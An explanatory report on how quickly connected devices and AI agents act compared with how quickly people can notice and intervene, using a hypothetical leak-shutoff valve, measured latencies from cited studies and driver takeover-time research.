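# Human control of connected devices that act faster than people can respond

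## Connected devices, automatic action and human control

The Internet of Things (IoT) refers to physical devices that sense or change their surroundings and exchange data and commands over a network. They include door locks, thermostats, pumps, cameras, factory machines and the valves in a building's plumbing. Engineers disagree about where the category ends, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stated in a presentation that no universally accepted definition exists. NIST's glossary does define an individual IoT device, which must have at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Ethernet or Wi-Fi. An actuator is the part that changes something physical, such as a valve, lock, motor, relay or brake.

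Many of these devices act on their own readings, and people learn of the action later or not at all. People usually buy them so that they can act when nobody is there, such as when a pipe bursts at three in the morning. But the devices also act when their readings are wrong, so it matters at what stage a person could still have changed the outcome.

### From wet floor to closed valve

In a hypothetical building with several tenants, a leak sensor sits on the basement floor. One tenant is a small clinic that needs running water to wash hands and clean instruments. The equipment is ordinary. ADI Global Distribution, for instance, lists a shutoff system with sensors where floods tend to start (washing machine, water heater, sinks, dishwasher) and an electronic valve in the main supply line. IAPMO's plumbing standard, *Electronic Plumbing Supply System Integrity Protection Devices* (2018), covers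 such systems in commercial buildings as well as houses.

When water reaches the sensor, the sensor signals the controller. The controller "decides" only in the sense that it applies a rule, which in the simplest case is "if wet, close". It then powers the valve, and once it detects that the valve has closed, it switches a relay that can alert a remote monitoring service.

Engineers call this arrangement a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. As defined in NIST's *Control Loop*, the controller interprets sensor signals using set points, or target values, and sends commands to the actuators. Disturbances then change the process, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle starts again. One cycle can take anything from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST's 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (its term for programmable systems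 that interact with the physical world).

A thermostat, the usual textbook case, corrects its own errors. If it overheats the room, the next reading is too high and the heating goes off. The leak valve can't do this because, although its controller confirms that the valve has closed, nothing in the loop checks whether there was a leak. If a cleaner tips a bucket of water over the sensor, the controller receives the same signal as it would from a burst pipe and shuts off the clinic's water.

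WaterCop's *Classic MultiSense Sensor Hub Manual* describes a system in which the valve stays closed until someone resets it manually. This is sensible after a real leak, since a valve that reopened as soon as the floor dried would start the flood again. After a false reading, the same feature prolongs the harm from losing water until someone resets the valve.

The harm from a false leak reading depends partly on where the plumber installs the shutoff valve. Danfoss' *Solenoid valves for leak detection* notes that the valve can go on the building's main supply or on the pipe to a single room or appliance. With the same sensors and software, a false reading would stop someone from doing a wash if the valve is on the branch that feeds a basement laundry, but would cut off the clinic's water if it is on the main.

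The system can also make the opposite error and miss a real leak. An installer could make false closures rarer by requiring a second wet sensor, a longer wet reading, or a person's confirmation, but each of these lets a real leak run longer.

### What a network adds to a thermostat or a fuse

Devices have long acted faster than people can respond. A fuse melts before anyone notices the excess current and without anyone's approval, and few people would say that fuses have weakened human control over electricity. But a fuse does one thing in one place, for a physical reason that an electrician can explain beforehand. According to NIST, much of today's equipment came about when engineers added computing and networking to existing physical systems, often in place of mechanical controls. Networking added new ways for a device's action to start and to go wrong.

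One of them is remote command. *IQ Water Valve Case Study*, a vendor's account, describes a homeowner whose outdoor pipe cracked after several freezes and thaws and leaked behind the foundation wall. His phone showed a flood alert, but the valve had not closed. He had believed it would close automatically, but during earlier testing he had forgotten to restore the rule linking it to the flood sensor. He shut off the water from the app instead. A vendor has every reason to publish a story that ends well, but this one also shows that an owner can be wrong about whether a device will act on its own. Anyone else who obtained his login could also send commands through the app.

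Shared software is also a risk. According to NIST, older industrial control systems were isolated and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, while newer ones use standard computers, operating systems and network protocols and are far less isolated from the outside world. A flaw in common software, or a bad update to it, could affect every valve that runs it, whereas a worn spring in a mechanical thermostat affects one room.

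The rule may also be stored and run on a distant server. Many households automate their devices through trigger-action platforms, online services on which a user writes rules of the form "if this happens, do that". *Ruledger* (2024), a study of how to secure these platforms, notes that they may belong to third parties. It gives the example of an attacker who sends a platform a false location, triggering the rule that opens a smart lock while nobody is home. If the clinic's building ran its leak rule on such a service, a lost connection could prevent the valve from closing, and a manager who wanted to know why it had closed on another occasion might have to ask a company in another country. Automatic shutoff does not require a distant server, because the sensor can be wired to a controller in the same basement.

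Finally, one device can set off another. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, a system for finding conflicts among smart-home rules, construct a scenario (it is not a recorded incident) from three rules that look harmless:

- a robot vacuum cleans the apartment on a schedule;
- the entrance motion sensor sets a flag for "someone is present";
- the front door unlocks when that flag comes on during the day.

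A robot vacuum rolls through the hallway of an empty apartment, the motion sensor detects it, and the door unlocks. Someone reading the rules one at a time would miss the problem, because the rule that starts the vacuum and the rule that unlocks the door are linked by the vacuum's route across the floor.

The leak valve can be subject to a similar conflict. *TAPFixer* (2024), a tool for repairing home-automation rules, includes a safety requirement that the water valve should be on when there is smoke. If a fire sets off sprinklers and their water reaches the basement sensor, the leak rule requires the valve to be closed while the smoke rule requires it to be open. If the sprinklers draw on the same main, closing the valve could cut off their water.

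### Latency, delegated action and the intervention window

When the valve closes at three in the morning, a person has in a sense already made the choice by installing the system and accepting its rule. A delegated action is one that a device takes under a rule, goal or permission that a person set earlier. The delegation may be narrow ("close this valve if this sensor is wet") or broad ("prevent water damage"). The person who delegates an action may not be the one affected by it. For example, the clinic's staff may never have seen the rule that cut off their water.

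Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, or between two named stages of that response. The stages need to be named because the latency depends on which ones are measured. For example, the time from water reaching the sensor to a signal reaching the controller is shorter than the time from water reaching the sensor to the valve closing fully.

For human control a different interval matters more. The intervention window is the time between the first sign that a person could notice and the last moment at which acting would still prevent the effect. If the first sign comes at time *t*₁ and the last useful moment at *t*₂, the window is

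*W* = *t*₂ − *t*₁

and a person can intervene only if the time to notice, the time to understand and the time to act add up to no more than *W*. The last useful moment comes somewhat before the effect itself, since a command to cancel also needs time to arrive.

The length of the window therefore depends not just on the device's speed but also, in large part, on which sign and which effect are being considered. In the system that ADI Global Distribution lists, the relay switches after the valve has closed. If an alert from that relay is the building manager's first sign, it comes too late to prevent the closure. There may still be ample time to protect the clinic, which could have stored water or no patients until nine. A caretaker who happens to be in the basement, however, may see the spilled bucket before the water reaches the sensor.

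NIST's guide lists two considerations for designers that conflict here. People may be unable to meet a system's timing requirements reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary. But according to the guide, human oversight and control of a potentially dangerous process are also essential in most safety-critical operations. Such oversight may seem unimportant for the leak valve, but it matters more if the tenant upstairs cannot do without water.

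### Approval, veto and review

Discussions of human control rely heavily on the word "loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the usage to a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues, possibly one of the earliest of its kind, in which a second circuit extends a sensor-actuator loop to include a person. The usage has since moved far from that drawing. In *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI, DiNapoli (2026) gives the common meanings. A human "in the loop" takes part directly in the process, a human "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human "off the loop" is absent. *Humanwashing* objects that such labels convey little about what is happening. The objection seems fair, and a more informative test is to check what a device, such as a valve, does when the person does nothing.

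When each action needs approval, the manager's phone shows the alert and the water keeps running until she taps "close". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, calls this role constitutive, because the process produces no output without the person. This is the strongest control available in principle, but in that paper's view routine approval supplies no oversight at all, as when a manager taps "close" at every alert without looking. AI agents, programs built on a language model that choose and issue commands in pursuit of a goal, also work partly this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that designers have them ask users for approval as they go, which blurs the line between using the system and overseeing it.

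Supervision with a veto makes action the default. The controller announces that it will close the valve, then closes it unless somebody cancels first. Baum and Laux call this human role corrective, meaning that the person stands outside the normal chain of causes but can stop or change what it produces. The veto's usefulness depends on the length of the delay. The manager has no practical chance to cancel with two seconds' notice. Ten minutes would give her time to phone the clinic, but if a pipe has burst, water could keep running into the basement during that time.

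When people review the action afterwards, the valve closes at once, and the manager then examines the log, reopens the supply and perhaps changes the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related position, "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This approach works well for large numbers of devices, but people notice individual harm late. For example, the clinic's lost morning would be hard to find in a yearly summary of closures across fifty buildings.

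These arrangements fit into a broader division of control by when people exercise it. Advance control covers what people decide before any water appears, such as which sensors count, which pipe the valve sits on and whether the clinic has a separate supply. Live control is approval or veto while the response is under way. Approval counts as live control even though it comes before the valve closes, because the water is already on the floor. Retrospective control covers review, reversal and correction. The "over the loop" position combines advance and retrospective control but excludes live control. The categories also overlap when events repeat, since a manager who rewrites the rule after a false closure is correcting the last response and governing the next.

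Oversight also takes time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models it as a second control loop around the first, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. It separates a real-time layer, such as a system's operator, from a systemic layer, such as its developer. The operator can pass problems he cannot fix to the developer. In the basement example, if the manager's loop takes longer than the intervention window, she cannot intervene in time, even though she formally belongs to the real-time layer.

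### Where the phrase "temporal reflex" comes from

In this report, a temporal reflex is a response that a device completes before a person could deliberate about it. The phrase originally had a different meaning in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it. Pilotta (2015), in *The Net and the World of Time Travel*, draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and argues that people always act within a horizon of retained past and expected future, which shapes what counts as possible for them and for their society. His "time reflex" is the relation between that horizon and a society's structure, including its sense of what is impossible. Mickunas and Pilotta apply the idea to connected devices in organisations in *The Internet of Things and Temporal Reflex*, a chapter of their 2023 book *A Critical Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter's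 abstract describes "a self-pacing system" that creates some possibilities as unintended consequences, and argues that people can reduce the risk by anticipating them. Neither the 2015 paper nor the abstract gives a measure of reaction time. The definition used here keeps the interest in anticipation and adds the speed of the response.

When a device responds too quickly for a person to act, people can only exercise control before or after the response. In the clinic's building, somebody chose the rule and placed the valve beforehand, and somebody can read the log and use the manual reset afterwards. These controls all belong to the manager, the installer or the manufacturer, so the clinic that loses its water may have none of them.

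## How long a connected device takes to act

Several separate delays lie between the first water on the basement floor and the closed valve. In the clinic's building they are:

- sampling, the wait until the sensor takes its next reading;
- local processing, in which the sensor's electronics turn the reading into a message;
- network, the message's trip to the controller;
- decision, in which the controller applies its rule;
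- command, the order's trip to the valve;
- movement, while a motor turns the valve;
- confirmation, the report that the valve has closed.

The time from wet floor to closed valve is the sum of all but the last:

*T* = *t*(sampling) + *t*(processing) + *t*(network) + *t*(decision) + *t*(command) + *t*(movement)

Confirmation comes after the water has stopped, so it adds nothing to *T*.

Engineers call a list like this a latency budget because each stage uses part of the time the task allows. If a response must finish within two seconds and the valve takes one and a half to turn, all the other stages must fit in the remaining half second.

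If an event is equally likely to occur at any moment, a device that checks its sensor every *P* seconds detects it *P*/2 seconds late on average and *P* seconds late at worst. This sampling delay averages half a second for a device that checks once a second and half an hour for a cloud service that checks once an hour.

### Why the average is not enough

The time a device takes to act usually varies from one action to the next, and engineers call this variation jitter. *Sugar Shack 4.0* (Bernard, Grondin and Lavoie, 2025), a study of an automated maple-syrup plant, cites an earlier experiment in which software services on a network controlled an electric motor. The round trip from measurement to command averaged 189.6 milliseconds (ms), with a jitter of 32 ms, and each control cycle lasted 300 ms. The average round trip was more than 100 ms shorter than the cycle, but the slowest took 354.5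 ms, so at least one command came after its cycle had ended.

This is why engineers also report percentiles. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of runs finish, so one run in twenty takes longer. A valve that closes once a year would be that slow about once in twenty years, but a company with fifty such valves would see two or three slow closures a year.

Slow runs matter most for flood damage, but fast runs matter more for judging whether a person could have cancelled a false closure, because they leave the least time to do it.

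### A light that switches in about a tenth of a second

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, timed each stage of a working home-automation system. AI agents on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer controlled lights, switches and other household devices. The agents sent their commands over MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol in which a central program called a broker passes each message to the machines that have subscribed to it. The Intel computer then forwarded the commands to Home Assistant, which is open-source smart-home software.

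The researchers timed 150 runs of a command that switched a light, with these results in milliseconds:

| Stage | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the command to the broker | 36.4 | 36.0 | 38 |
| Home Assistant reads the light's current state | 28.6 | 29.0 | 31 |
| Home Assistant switches the light | 27.6 | 26.0 | 64 |
| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 | 24.0 | 31 |
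| Whole sequence | 116.7 | 114.5 | 152 |

The mean times for the four stages add up to the total of 116.7 ms. Their 95th percentiles add up to 164 ms, which is more than the 95th percentile of 152 ms for the whole sequence, because a run that is slow at one stage is usually not slow at the others too. Adding up the worst cases for each stage therefore gives a safe but pessimistic time budget.

Messaging took less than a third of the time. The stage involving the light itself varied most, with a 95th percentile more than twice the mean. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how quickly devices respond. The system had finished switching the light after about 93 ms, and confirmation took the last 24 ms.

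The delay also depended on which computers were used. Messages from the small Intel machine to the Mac mini took about 64 ms, compared with 36 ms in the main test. When one agent sent the same command to four others in turn, the mean sending time rose from 35 ms to 55 ms, while a single broadcast to all four still took 35 ms.

These figures leave out two stages of the latency budget: the time a sensor takes to detect something and the time the agent takes to decide. Timing started only when the agent issued its command. The agents ran on large language models in the cloud, and their decisions could easily have taken longer than everything in the table.

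The measurements also come from a light, which has no moving parts. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a door lock takes about 500 ms to act, a motorised valve 1 to 2 seconds, and a solid-state relay (an electronic switch) under 5 ms, but their experiment did not time any of the three. By these estimates, an automatic monitor that detected the command within 117 ms might still stop a valve halfway, but a relay would have switched long before then.

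### When the valve is slower than the network

Bernard and colleagues installed their system in a large maple-syrup boiling centre in Quebec and measured its valves over a whole season, from 13 March to 28 April 2025. Fifty electric valve actuators directed sap and syrup through the pipes. Small networked controllers read the sensors and moved the valves. A server in the plant held the automation logic and exchanged messages with the controllers over Wi-Fi, again using MQTT.

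A message typically took about a tenth of a second to get from a device to the server. The server detected the valve starting to move two to three seconds after issuing a command, and the valve reached its final position after about six seconds. The valve's full sweep nominally takes four of those six seconds.

Part of the two-to-three-second wait comes from how the plant measured it. The controllers reported each valve's position once a second, so a valve could have been moving for up to a second before a report showed it. Bernard and colleagues point out that this is why the readings cluster around two and three seconds. For the same reason, a person watching the plant's dashboard would still have seen a stationary valve after it had started to close.

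The plant could also lock out a section of pipe automatically after a fault by closing its valves and stopping its pump. In 34 such cases, the time from the fault to the end of the lockout was similar to the time for an ordinary valve command, because both used the same valves.

A faster network that cut the message time from 100 ms to 10 ms would save less than a tenth of a second out of six. The researchers considered the delays acceptable for making syrup because the shortest operation, a sequence of three valve movements, took 12 seconds, and others took minutes. Six seconds would be far too long for a machine that has to stop before it reaches someone's hand.

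### The leak valve in numbers

These two studies give a rough device-side time for the clinic's building. Both estimates assume that the leak sensor takes a reading once a second, as the syrup plant's sensors did, and that its message takes a tenth of a second. Applying a rule as simple as "if wet, close" takes negligible time. The remaining time depends on the valve. One estimate uses the command time that Zhan and colleagues measured and their approximation for a motorised valve, and the other uses the syrup plant's slower equipment.

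| Stage | Fast valve | Slow valve |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next reading | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Message to the controller | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Command until the valve starts to move | 0.1 s | 2 s |
| Valve movement | 1–2 s | 4 s |
| Wet sensor to closed valve | 1.7–2.7 s | 6.6 s |

The clinic's water supply would shut off roughly two to seven seconds after the sensor got wet. Neither study tested a leak valve, and real products will differ. If the installer also required the sensor to stay wet for longer, say ten seconds, to avoid false closures, that setting would add more time than all the other stages together.

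The slow valve closes in seven seconds, which is fast enough to limit a flood. If a broken pipe released 20 litres a minute, about 2 litres would escape while the valve closed. The next section covers how quickly people notice and respond, which determines whether the caretaker with the spilled bucket could stop a false closure in that time.

### When the connection drops

All of these figures apply only when the network is working. Zhan and colleagues also switched off the Wi-Fi on the Android phone that ran one of their agents. The agent took 35.7 seconds to reconnect by another route, about 300 times as long as the whole light-switching sequence. During that time nobody could send it a command or see what it was doing.

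Nearly all of the delay (33.6 seconds) came from restoring the underlying network connection. Reconnecting to the messaging broker, which the researchers tested separately, took an average of 9.3 ms over 50 trials. The backup route was a USB link intended for software developers, and Zhan and colleagues expect that a phone switching to a mobile network would usually recover sooner.

Battery-powered household sensors often use low-power mesh networks instead of Wi-Fi. Devices in these networks pass on each other's radio messages, and each step from one device to the next is called a hop. *Zigbee vs. Matter over Thread* (Nobile, Palmese and colleagues, 2026) reports a test-bench comparison of two common types, Zigbee and Thread. Zigbee is older. Thread is one of the networks that carry Matter, a newer standard meant to let products from different manufacturers work together.

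Over a single hop, Zigbee's round trip was about 30% quicker than Thread's. With more hops, Thread's delay rose steadily, while Zigbee's rose steeply and some of its messages were lost. In a separate test with five hops, only 94 of 180 Zigbee commands reached their destination. Thread delivered commands reliably at every distance tested. Some of Zigbee's delay and message loss might be due to the equipment, since the test setup used different radio adapters to coordinate the two networks.

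The ranking reversed when a device failed. The researchers set up a small network with two possible routes, cut the power to whichever device was relaying the messages, and timed the gap until messages arrived by the other route, repeating the test 30 times for each network. Zigbee recovered in 0.36 seconds on average and Thread in 24 seconds. Zigbee looks for a new route as soon as it detects a broken link. Thread devices exchange periodic announcements and wait until a neighbour has missed several before treating it as gone. This keeps the network stable and avoids unnecessary traffic, but it delays recovery from a sudden failure.

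A flooded basement could cause such a failure. If the leak sensor relayed its message through a mains-powered plug near the floor, the water might disable the plug before it could pass the message on. With Thread's average recovery time, the valve would close about half a minute after the leak began instead of within seven seconds. At 20 litres a minute, the delay would let out another 8 litres.

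### Rules that wait for the cloud

The largest delays come from services that check for events only occasionally. IFTTT ("If This Then That") is a trigger-action platform that links devices and websites. Mi, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Characterization of IFTTT*, ran seven popular rules 50 times each over three days, after making sure the home's internet connection was working well. One rule turned on a Philips Hue light when somebody pressed a WeMo wall switch.

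For four of the seven rules, including that one, the median delay was 84 seconds. A quarter of the runs took more than 122 seconds, and the longest delay was 15 minutes. Someone who pressed the switch and waited a minute and a half for the light would reasonably conclude that something was broken.

The researchers timed the steps in a typical run of the light-switch rule, using their own server in place of the manufacturers' online services for the switch and the light. The server received notice of the press and acknowledged it within 0.16 seconds. Nothing further happened until 81.1 seconds after the press, when IFTTT next checked the server for new events. The light was on at 83.8 seconds. Waiting for that check therefore made up about 97% of the delay, and all the communication between the home, the researchers' server and IFTTT took less than three seconds.

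To confirm the cause, Mi and colleagues replaced parts of the system with their own software. Replacing the services that handled the switch and the light made little difference, but replacing IFTTT's engine with a version that checked every second greatly reduced the delay. The remaining three rules, which began with a voice command to Amazon's Alexa, were already fast, and they inferred that IFTTT gave Alexa special treatment.

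Two rules with the same trigger could also act at very different times. In 20 tests of two rules that both responded to a new email, one action came anywhere from 60 seconds before the other to 140 seconds after it. If the building manager had used one rule to close the valve and another to send her an alert, she could not have relied on the alert to know when the valve closed.

These measurements are nine years old, and the platform has changed. According to IFTTT's help page, rules with "realtime" triggers now normally run within a few seconds because the device's service notifies IFTTT when something happens. For other rules, IFTTT checks the service every 5 minutes on the two most expensive plans, every 15 minutes on the Starter plan and every hour on the free plan. The company that connects a device to the platform decides which type of trigger to offer, and users cannot change it.

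On the free plan, a rule of the slower type would close the clinic's valve an average of half an hour after the leak started, and an hour at worst. At 20 litres a minute, 600 litres would leak into the basement in half an hour. The valve and the sensor could be the same models as in the seven-second version.

In a false alarm, the long wait would give a caretaker plenty of time to mop up the spilled water and switch off the rule, but only if he knew that a closure was coming. The platform could not warn him because it would not have detected the event yet. The wait would also vary from one spill to the next, depending on when the last check took place.

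### Local and cloud control

A cloud service that does not wait between checks can still be slower than a controller in the building. *Improving Response Time of Home IoT Services in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a system in which a camera recognises what someone is doing and turns on a light. The study measured the time from capturing the image to controlling the light when the person was reading:

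| Where recognition happens | How the command reaches the light | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| In the home | Locally | 0.81 s |
| In the home | Through a remote server | 3.67 s |
| In the cloud | Through a remote server | 4.27 s |
| In the cloud | Through IFTTT | 4.61 s |

Most of the difference comes from sending the command through a remote server, which added 2.86 seconds. Moving the recognition to the cloud as well added another 0.6 seconds. A camera that does recognition on the device would therefore remove little of the delay if the light were still connected through its manufacturer's cloud.

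Local control could also be slow. When recognition and control both ran in the home, the system took 1.58 seconds to respond to someone using a laptop or phone and 3.09 seconds to respond to someone drinking water. Recognising what a person is doing is harder than detecting that a sensor is wet, and the time it takes can depend on the activity.

A product labelled "local" may also send a command locally for only part of its route. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) describes how Alexa handles a spoken request to control a device. The speaker uploads the recording to Amazon's cloud, which identifies the device and the action requested. The command then goes either through the speaker over a local radio link, or from Amazon's cloud to the device manufacturer's cloud and back to the home. The first route is shorter, but both need the internet because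 Amazon's cloud interprets the request. If the building's connection failed, the manager could not close the valve by voice, even if the valve's radio were a few metres from the speaker.

### How long an AI agent takes to decide

Deciding takes almost no time when the controller only applies a fixed rule, but it can be the longest stage when a language model has to work out what to do.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) measured the time from a user's command to a finished plan of action. Home assistants that used language models in the cloud took about 5 seconds on average, but this varied widely with network and server conditions. Assistants that ran smaller models locally avoided the trip to a server but lost its computing power, and they were slower still. The study attributes the difference mainly to how well OpenAI had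 optimised its cloud service.

If one of these cloud assistants sent its commands through the pipeline that Zhan and colleagues timed, the decision would account for about 98% of the delay before the light's new state was confirmed, so a faster home network would barely shorten it.

Newer designs have cut the decision time by avoiding text generation. A normal language model writes out its command word by word, whereas *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) uses a model that scores a fixed list of options. For "dim the living room light to 40%", it first picks the room from those in the home, then a device in that room, and then an operation that the device supports. On a single workstation graphics card, the system took a median of 0.17 seconds per request to make about five such choices. A conventional model of similar size that the researchers trained for the same task took roughly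 half a second.

Speed alone is a poor guide to which system to trust with a valve. The fastest system in the comparison took less than a tenth of a second, but it got only 50.5% of requests completely right in a test with unfamiliar homes and altered device descriptions. Masood and colleagues' own system got 85.3% right, but still failed on about one request in seven. The homes were simulated, so the times include the decision but not any physical movement.

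The 5-second and 0.17-second results come from different tests on different hardware, so they do not show a thirtyfold improvement on the same job. They also concern short household requests, and an agent that has to look up information, plan several steps and check the results will need more time. Still, they show that users cannot rely on an agent's slowness for safety. A five-second pause, though not intended as a safeguard, gives a user who can see the proposed plan some chance to cancel it, while 0.17 seconds is too short for the user to react.

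### A slow planner above fast local loops

Designers can divide the work between two layers so that not every physical response has to wait for a language model or a distant server. A slow planner chooses goals, schedules or limits, and a controller next to the equipment applies them in a fast control loop. The planner might take five seconds or an hour, but the control loop keeps running in the meantime.

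Industrial engineers used this arrangement before language models. Bock (2021), in *Evaluation of network conditions on the performance of an Industrial IoT control and monitoring system*, built a test plant from several electric motors. A remote controller coordinated the whole system, but each motor had a local controller that ran it directly and contained its safety functions, so those functions did not have to wait for the coordinator. Response times rose considerably when Bock moved the coordinator from the local network to an internet connection, and they also rose with jitter and lost messages. Software that predicted the delayed readings helped, but it did not restore the performance of the local network.

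The local layer can be much faster than a cloud assistant without using unusual technology. Bernard and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a pilot system that controlled the pressure in a pipe. Each cycle required several software services to pass data to one another, and took an average of 62 ms over Wi-Fi and 51 ms over a wired connection. The wired version could have completed nearly a hundred cycles during a single five-second decision.

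The syrup plant shows how designers decide which controls have to be local. Bernard and colleagues put almost all the automation on the plant's server. They judged that a valve left open during a lost connection would do no harm as long as its part of the plant was isolated, but that a pump left running might, so they programmed the pump's own controller to pause it whenever the connection dropped. For processes with tighter deadlines, they propose moving more of the logic onto the devices.

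Under the same division, the basement controller in the clinic's building would hold the rule "if wet, close the valve." An AI agent could adjust the settings, for example by shortening the time the sensor must read wet before the valve closes during a holiday, when a leak might go unnoticed for days. The agent could take a minute to make that change, or lose its internet connection, without delaying the valve.

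This division also means that a mistake can take effect well after it is made. Suppose the agent gets the clinic's opening days wrong and applies the holiday setting during a normal week. Nothing happens at first, so the manager has hours or days to find the error in the settings. Then a cleaner spills water, and the local controller acts on the wrong setting within seconds.

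## How long a person takes to notice, understand and intervene

A false reading from the leak sensor would shut off the clinic's water within about two to seven seconds. Live control is possible only if a person's response and the device's time to obey both fit into *H*, the time from the first noticeable sign to the harm:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(obey) ≤ *H*

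Subtracting *t*(obey) from *H* leaves the intervention window, *W*, for the four human steps.

In practice the steps overlap a little. A driver can reach for the steering wheel while still looking to see what is wrong, so adding up the time for each step slightly overestimates the total. The estimate will be too short if it leaves out a step, and understanding is easy to leave out because nobody can see it happen.

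### At the panel and away from it

Suppose the clinic's building has a control panel that shows "sensor wet" as soon as the message reaches the controller, with a "cancel" button beside it. A person would then have 1.1 to 2.1 seconds before the faster of the two valves in the previous section finished closing, and 6 seconds before the slower one did.

One person is watching the panel and a camera feed of the basement, where a cleaner has just knocked over a bucket. The building manager is elsewhere with her phone in her pocket. She has to feel it buzz, take it out, read the alert and phone the caretaker to ask whether there is a leak. The times below are assumptions that are generous to both the person at the panel and the manager.

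| Step | Watching the panel | Phone in a pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 s | 15 s |
| Understand | 1 s | 90 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Act | 0.7 s | 5 s |
| Total for the person | 2.7 s | 120 s |

The person at the panel is too late to stop the fast valve. With the slow valve, a cancel command might take 2 seconds to have any effect, as the closing command does, which brings the total to 4.7 seconds and leaves 1.3 seconds to spare. Without the camera picture, however, the person would have to find out whether the leak was real, and would be too late to stop the slow valve too.

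A caretaker who sees the bucket tip over has a better chance. If the water takes five seconds to reach the sensor, he has about seven seconds to stop even the fast valve, which is enough if the switch is within a few steps.

The manager can't stop either valve from closing, but she may still be able to protect the clinic. If it has enough stored water for 20 minutes, she can spend two minutes finding out what happened and then ask the caretaker to reset the valve by hand. If the water stops while a nurse is doing a procedure that needs it running, she doesn't have those two minutes. And if the manager is asleep, the first step alone could take hours, so doing the other three faster would make no difference.

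If the leak were real and the valve waited for her approval, about 40 litres would reach the basement floor in the same two minutes before she tapped "close", at 20 litres a minute. If the slow valve closed automatically, the total would be about 2 litres.

### Taking over from an automated car

The 2.7 seconds at the panel is close to the time a driver needs to take back control from an automated car, which researchers have measured many times. This takeover time runs from a request or critical event to the driver's first control input after a period of automation. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while software steers and controls the speed. Then a tone sounds or an obstacle appears, and the simulator records when the participant brakes or turns the wheel.

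The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation at level 2 or higher. They included theses and conference papers, but only studies that measured the time from a clear starting signal to braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies supplied 520 average times from 4,556 participants. Ten studies reported only medians, which tend to be lower than means because a few people respond very slowly, so the researchers multiplied those medians by 1.123 to make them comparable.

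They then analysed the times in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a phone. This isolates the effect of the phone because the rest of the experiment stays the same. Second, they correlated conditions with takeover times across all studies. This uses more data but can mislead, because studies differ in several ways at once. For example, low-cost simulators are common at universities, where participants are often students. Third, they combined the two approaches in a statistical model.

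The 520 times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most were near the low end, with a long tail of slow ones. Each time is itself an average over a group of drivers, so individual drivers must vary even more.

The shortest and longest mean times come from very different tasks. The mean was 0.87 seconds in an experiment where participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and 19.8 seconds in one where the car gave them a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference using earlier research on braking, which distinguished how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they are motivated to respond. When drivers have time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

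A mean takeover time is therefore not a fixed human limit. The takeover time of 0.87 seconds is close to how quickly people can respond when they know what to look for and have one possible response. The time of 19.8 seconds is closer to how long they choose to take when they want to look around first. A person deciding whether to reopen a clinic's water supply is more like the second group.

Drivers are better placed to intervene than most owners of connected devices. They are sitting at the controls, they know the car may need them, and the hazard is usually straight ahead. A building manager may have none of these advantages.

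### What makes people faster or slower

Comparisons within the same study gave these average differences in mean takeover time:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound rather than a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

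The result for sound comes from five or fewer studies, so it is less certain than the others. Vibration gave the same improvement over a purely visual request.

Urgency had a large effect in all three analyses. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, which generally meant a collision within 8 seconds, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one. With the other conditions held constant in the statistical model, the estimated time was 2.15 seconds at high urgency and 3.43 seconds at low urgency.

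The effect of a handheld device seems to be largely physical. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers spent more time moving their arms back to the controls than perceiving and processing the request. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), also found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind slowed drivers down, and that tasks occupying the hands as well slowed them further. The building manager's phone, however, is also her control, so holding it would help her unless she was absorbed in something else on the screen.

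Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the 129 studies put the same participants through several conditions, so the overall average includes many people who had already practised that day. But when a device rarely goes wrong, such as a valve that closes by mistake once every few years, its manager will nearly always respond as a beginner.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less involved in other tasks.

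In a more recent review of 51 studies of takeovers at levels 2 and 3, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis also found that drivers took longer when they had more time, by about 1.8% for each extra second. But they associated urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times, and heavier traffic with shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for both, including a delay of about half a second when other traffic was present. Their traffic result came from comparisons within studies, which deserve more weight than comparisons between studies with different roads, cars and instructions. Designers cannot safely assume that people will respond faster when a situation is busier or more urgent.

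### How much time to allow

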